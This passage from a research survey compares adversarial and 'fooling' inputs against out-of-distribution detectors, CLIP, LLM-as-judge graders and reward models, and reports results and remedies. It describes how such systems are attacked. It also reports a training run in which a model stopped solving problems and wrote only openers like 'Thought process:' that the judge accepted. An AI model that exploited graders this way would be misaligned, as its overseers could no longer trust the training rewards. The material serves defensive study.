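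SaGD's reported results are far better than those for ROSS, but the two defences faced different attacks. Li and colleagues tested SaGD with five standard attacks designed to change a classifier's label, not to raise or lower the familiarity score. On CIFAR-100, SaGD accepted 50.9% of unfamiliar pictures without an attack and 48.3% under PGD. PGD made detection slightly easier, so it can't have been a serious attack on the detector.

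In a third kind of attack, an altered familiar picture still passes the detector but gets a wrong label. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 add-on detectors on such pictures. Against PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 11 of the 16 did worse than chance. The Mahalanobis detector did best, with an AUROC of 0.845, but the attack was not designed to fool it. Against DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary, plain confidence did better than Mahalanobis, with an AUROC of 0.869 compared with 0.796.

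Lorenz and colleagues count a detector as successful when it flags a perturbed photograph. Li and colleagues count it as successful when it accepts the photograph as familiar, because the picture still belongs to a known class. Each choice makes sense for some systems, but a detector with a perfect score under one would fail completely under the other. Even when the detector accepts a perturbed photograph, the classifier still has to label it correctly.

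### How the methods compare

The CIFAR-10 figures below come from different attacks and budgets, so they show what evidence exists for each method but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Perturbed photographs | Unfamiliar or meaningless inputs | Cost or main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | Attack succeeds on 72% at 8/255, with refusals free | Refused all noise perturbed by up to 0.03 | Refuses almost unchanged pictures |
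| CPR | Attack succeeds on 43% at 8/255, with refusals free | No obvious protection against static | A short PGD run for every input |
| RATIO | 70.5% correct at L2 0.5; 29% at 8/255 | AUROC 0.84 after an L2 attack of 1 | Attacks on two sets of pictures in training; 2.6 points of clean accuracy |
| JEM-0 | 40.5% correct at L2 0.5; 7% at 8/255 | AUROC 0.15 after an L2 attack of 1 | Often confident about plain noise |
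| Certified detector | No protection for the labels | Proven limit on confidence near each checked image | Covers only those neighbourhoods |
| ROSS | Does not correct labels | AUROC 0.59 at 8/255 | Weaker detection of unattacked pictures |
| SaGD | AUROC counts acceptance, not the right label | AUROC 0.95 under PGD aimed at the label | Full retraining; little evidence from adaptive attacks |

### How a test can mislead

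A defence that detects unmodified noise may still fail when an attacker modifies the noise. Outlier Exposure separated smoothed noise from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.993, but the AUROC fell to zero after an L2 attack of size 1 on the noise.

Testing a defence against attacks in one direction doesn't show how well it resists attacks in the other. At 8/255, PRO looks slightly better than guessing if the attacker lowers the classifier's confidence on familiar pictures, and nearly useless if the attacker raises it on unfamiliar ones. RATIO's AUROCs cover only the second kind of attack, because Augustin and colleagues compared attacked unfamiliar pictures with unaltered familiar ones. An attacker might also be able to lower the confidence on the familiar pictures.

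Lorenz and colleagues make adaptive attacks the last of four levels of testing, and don't think surviving them should be the ultimate goal for an OOD detector. That is reasonable for a detector meant to catch accidents, such as a camera pointing at the wrong scene. But that standard is too low when somebody is trying to get past the detector, and in that case results against ordinary PGD are weak evidence of security.

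Scoring rules need to penalise refusals too. One of Chen and colleagues' rules gives a penalty of (1 − r/ε)² for refusing a picture that has changed by r, where ε is the perturbation budget. The penalty is 1 for refusing an unaltered picture and 0.25 for refusing one changed by half the budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CCAT's average loss under this rule was 0.984 out of 1, compared with 0.507 for adversarial training with a threshold. The right penalty depends on the system, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve showing how the error rate changes as refusals of larger and larger perturbations start to count as errors.

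A joint evaluation would use one threshold, set on ordinary pictures, for every test below. The attacks would target the classifier and detector together.

| Starting input | What the attacker wants | What the defence should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | No attacker | Give the right label |
| Familiar picture, limited change | An accepted wrong label | Give the right label; count refusals separately |
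| Familiar picture, limited change | A refusal | Give the right label |
| Unfamiliar picture, limited change | Acceptance as any class | Refuse |
| Noise, a black image or a pattern, unlimited change | Acceptance of something people can't recognise | Refuse |

Using one threshold matters because accuracy without refusals and AUROC can both look good even if no single threshold gives acceptable results on every row. Chen and colleagues' curve covers the second and third rows, and RATIO's tests cover much of the fourth. The fifth row has the least evidence. The CCAT and RATIO tests kept the search within a set distance of its starting image, while the evolutionary searches that produced the original fooling images had no such limit.

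## Does the distinction hold for language models and image-text models?

Both threats have counterparts in text. An adversarial example becomes an edit that keeps the meaning but changes the model's output. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) gives captions such as "A woman stan3s in the dining area", which people read easily. A fooling example becomes a meaningless string that the model treats as meaningful. For example, language models that grade answers have marked a single colon as correct.

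The perturbation budget is hard to apply to text. A pixel value can rise by 1/255, but words have no such small steps. Researchers can count changed letters or words, but the count is a poor guide to meaning. Deleting "not" removes three letters and reverses a sentence, while replacing half the sentence's words with synonyms may leave its meaning unchanged. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, note that this makes robustness harder to define for language models. Copying the original label to every nearby input is also riskier, because a small edit can change the meaning.

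Chat models also differ from ordinary image classifiers in their outputs. A chat model can reply that a question makes no sense, so it can reject an input without a threshold or an extra class, though it may not do so. Language and image-text models are most like image classifiers when their output is narrow, such as a grade or a matching score.

### Questions cut down to one word

In 2018, Feng, Wallace and colleagues, in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, made fooling examples out of ordinary questions. Their method, input reduction, has three steps:

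1. Estimate how much the model's confidence in its answer would fall if each word were missing.
2. Delete the word that matters least.
3. Repeat for as long as the answer stays the same.

Given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla, one model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with 78% confidence. After input reduction cut the question to "did", the model gave the same correct answer with 91% confidence.

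The researchers also shortened questions about pictures and, in another task, sentences that a model had to compare with another sentence. For each task, they took 200 examples that the models had got right and gave people the full and shortened versions. They later retrained the models and repeated the test.

| Task | Words left | People's accuracy, full text | People's accuracy, shortened | Words left after retraining | People's accuracy, shortened, after retraining |
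|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 2.3 | 80.6% | 31.7% | 5.0 | 51.6% |
| Questions about a picture | 2.3 | 76.1% | 40.6% | 2.9 | 51.9% |
| Sentence pairs: one follows from the other | 1.5 | 76.4% | 27.7% | 2.2 | 32.4% |
| Sentence pairs: contradiction | 1.5 | 76.2% | 60.6% | 2.2 | 63.9% |
| Sentence pairs: neither | 1.5 | 55.4% | 52.7% | 2.2 | 50.5% |

The models still had the paragraph, picture or other sentence to work from. For example, "yellow" is a fair guess when the question is "Flower?" and the picture shows a yellow flower. But the models' high confidence is hard to justify when people do so much worse with the same information.

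A fooling example in text can also be very close to a real input, unlike static, which is far from any photograph. One paragraph named the practice grounds of two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos. When asked where the Broncos practised, the model treated "Broncos" as the least important word in the question. With that word removed, nobody can tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stayed at about 90%. As with Borji's erased images, the model's output stayed the same even though the right response had changed.

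Feng and colleagues retrained the models, rewarding them for spreading their probability evenly on shortened inputs. This barely affected accuracy on ordinary inputs. After retraining, the Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with 52% confidence. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not bring this improvement, much as training on plain noise did little to protect image classifiers from optimised noise. These were small, specialised models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

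### One image for many captions

CLIP turns an image and a caption into two vectors and scores the match by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and about 0 if the image and caption are unrelated. To make one image fit many captions, Freiberger and colleagues looked for the image x that would

maximise the lowest score s(x, c) over all the target captions c

CLIP's scores don't have to sum to one, so it can give an image a low score with every caption. It did this for plain noise, which scored at most 0.18 with any of the ten painting titles, but not for the optimised images.

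Freiberger and colleagues trace the weakness to a gap between CLIP's image vectors and its text vectors. A photograph that fits its caption well still scores only about 0.3, so an unnatural image can score higher. Suppose ten caption vectors each have a similarity of 0.3 with one another. A vector in their average direction has a similarity of √((1 + 9 × 0.3)/10), or about 0.61, with each of them. Real photographs don't produce such a vector, but a search over all possible images may find one that comes close.

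In a larger test, the researchers made images that were each meant to match the names of all 25 chosen ImageNet classes, and counted how many real photographs of those classes scored lower than these images. They used three search methods to make the images. One was a black-box attack, which evolved the input to an image decoder and needed only CLIP's scores. As a defence, they shifted the image and text vectors towards each other.

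| Search | Photographs outscored, original CLIP | Same image after the shift | New image made for the shifted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, from a random image | 99.9% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| PGD, from an existing picture | 99.8% | 1.9% | 44.6% |
| Black-box | 97.9% | 1.3% | 38.6% |

The remedy is much weaker than the third column suggests, because an attacker can search again. An image that outscores 39% to 63% of real photographs could still disrupt an image search engine by appearing in the results for dozens of searches. The original images also outscored 74% to 89% of photographs in the 975 classes they did not target.

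The other remedy was a detector, which separated PGD images from ordinary ones with 99% accuracy. Its training images also came from PGD, so this figure doesn't measure how well it handles an attacker who targets the detector. PGD worked when it could change pixel values by up to 15 out of 255, but gave poor results when the limit was 10 or less.

*FoCLIP* (2025) altered pictures to raise their CLIP scores while keeping them natural-looking. Converting the altered pictures to greyscale cut their scores by 63% on average, compared with 8.5% for unaltered pictures. A detector based on this difference was up to 91% accurate.

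### Graders that accept empty answers

Developers often train a language model by having it write many answers and rewarding the correct ones. When no simple rule can check the answers, a second language model acts as judge, comparing each answer with a reference and replying "yes" or "no". When one such training run collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) noticed that the model had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

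They then gave ten near-empty answers, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table shows how often the judges accepted them.

| Judge | Average | Worst answer and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
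| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These errors are false positives, like those on fooling examples, because the judge reports a match where there is none. The input is not a slightly altered correct answer. People can read "Thought process:", so the string is meaningless only as an answer. A judge also has an easier task than an image classifier, because one of its two labels is "no", which is correct here.

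That makes retraining straightforward. Zhao and colleagues labelled the first sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions "no" and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. None of the ten test answers was among the added sentences. The retrained 7B judge agreed with people about as well as before. Most of the improvement over plain Qwen2.5-7B came from ordinary training as a judge, which had already cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1%.

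Other remedies were less reliable. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4%. Hiding the question from Qwen2.5-72B cut its rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions.

Ten fixed strings are a weak test. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a search through the judges' own likely outputs. It found strings with acceptance rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set. They treat this as an upper bound, because more realistic strings were accepted much less often.

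Gupta and Joshi's survey also covers the opposite error, in which a checker rejects a correct answer because of how it is written. This is close to the small-edit threat because the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, as with "0.5" and "1/2". Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model wrongly rejected 16.2% and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A strict rule thus defends well against empty answers but poorly against harmless rewording. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of error.

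Newer judges vary widely in how often they accept empty or meaningless answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven judges with 14 kinds of such answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted essentially only one kind, and xVerify, a small specialised judge, accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of problems. Another specialised judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the model it was built from, although it was more accurate than that model on ordinary answers.

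Lyu and colleagues also asked which flaw a model would exploit during training. They multiplied how often the model writes a string by how often the judge accepts it. If a model writes 256 answers per training step, a string that makes up 2% of them and is accepted 60% of the time receives about 3.1 rewards per step, while one at 1% and 90% receives 2.3. The string with the highest product took over first in all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, while the string with the highest acceptance rate did so in only six.

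The researchers had to add these strings to the model's earlier training, because the model almost never wrote them unprompted (19 times in 174,760 answers). A model may therefore train for a long time without exploiting a weakness in the judge that an attacker who could submit answers directly would find at once.

### Reward models and unfamiliar answers

A reward model scores an answer's quality instead of giving a verdict. It learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models by training a language model to write answers that the target model scored highly but a second reward model scored very low. They treated this disagreement as a sign that an answer was both unfamiliar and poor.

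They compared this with an older attack that replaces words with synonyms. An attack succeeded if the target ranked the attacker's answer above an ordinary one but human judges preferred the ordinary one.

| Reward model | Synonym edits | Unfamiliar answers | What could earn a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 19.6% | 100% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13.2% | 83.0% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
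| Nemotron 340B | 17.9% | 78.9% | Leaving out punctuation |

Bukharin and colleagues call all of these adversarial examples, but the unfamiliar answers are much closer to fooling examples, because the search has no original to preserve. The comparison probably understates the danger from synonyms, because a synonym edit that raised the score without changing the quality would count as a failed attack. Such an edit would still show that the reward model was unstable.

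To repair the models, they added about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary answer was preferred to an attacking one, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before they began to exploit it. The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark also rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The process took three times as much computing. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the attacking answers were too alike. The method also misses any poor answer that both reward models score highly.

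### How do current models respond to noise and nonsense?

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,852 questions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, then replaced every X-ray with the same noise image or the same photograph of a cat. An ordinary classifier, which cannot decline to answer, answered "yes" to 76.6% of the questions with the noise image. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer 45% of the questions with the noise image and 86% with the cat photograph. Whenever it answered, it answered "no", as did two other models that normally use the image. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" for every image, including real X-rays.

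The option to refuse clearly helped Gemma, though Gemma used it less often for meaningless noise than for a recognisable cat. A "no" is safer than a false "yes" in most uses, but in medicine it could be mistaken for a clean result.

*MIRAGE* (2026) found that models asked about a picture that wasn't provided often describe one that would fit their answer, and that these descriptions look no different from descriptions of real pictures. Researchers now also use noise as a control. *To See or To Please* (2026), for instance, repeats each question with a black image, random noise and an unrelated picture, none of them optimised to fool the model.

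For text, Arena describes BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that use real terms from fields such as law and physics but make no sense. Three language models grade the replies. Clear rejections ranged from 2% of questions for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both at 48%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and made some models worse. The graders agreed only about 80% of the time, and one of them was the top-scoring model, so small differences in score mean little. The models tested date from early 2026 or before. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from before the third quarter of 2025 accepted such questions at least half the time.

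Unlike static, these questions might not look wrong to a reader without training in the field. Filters for improbable text are unlikely to help, because they catch gibberish more readily than fluent input.

Gibberish can cause a different kind of failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports extreme responses to random-looking characters. One Nemotron model correctly described its input as random-looking, then repeated a single symbol until it reached the length limit. Qwen3-14B first mistook a similar string for a foreign language. It then repeated a formatting marker for most of the next 14,774 tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) before offering to help with any questions.
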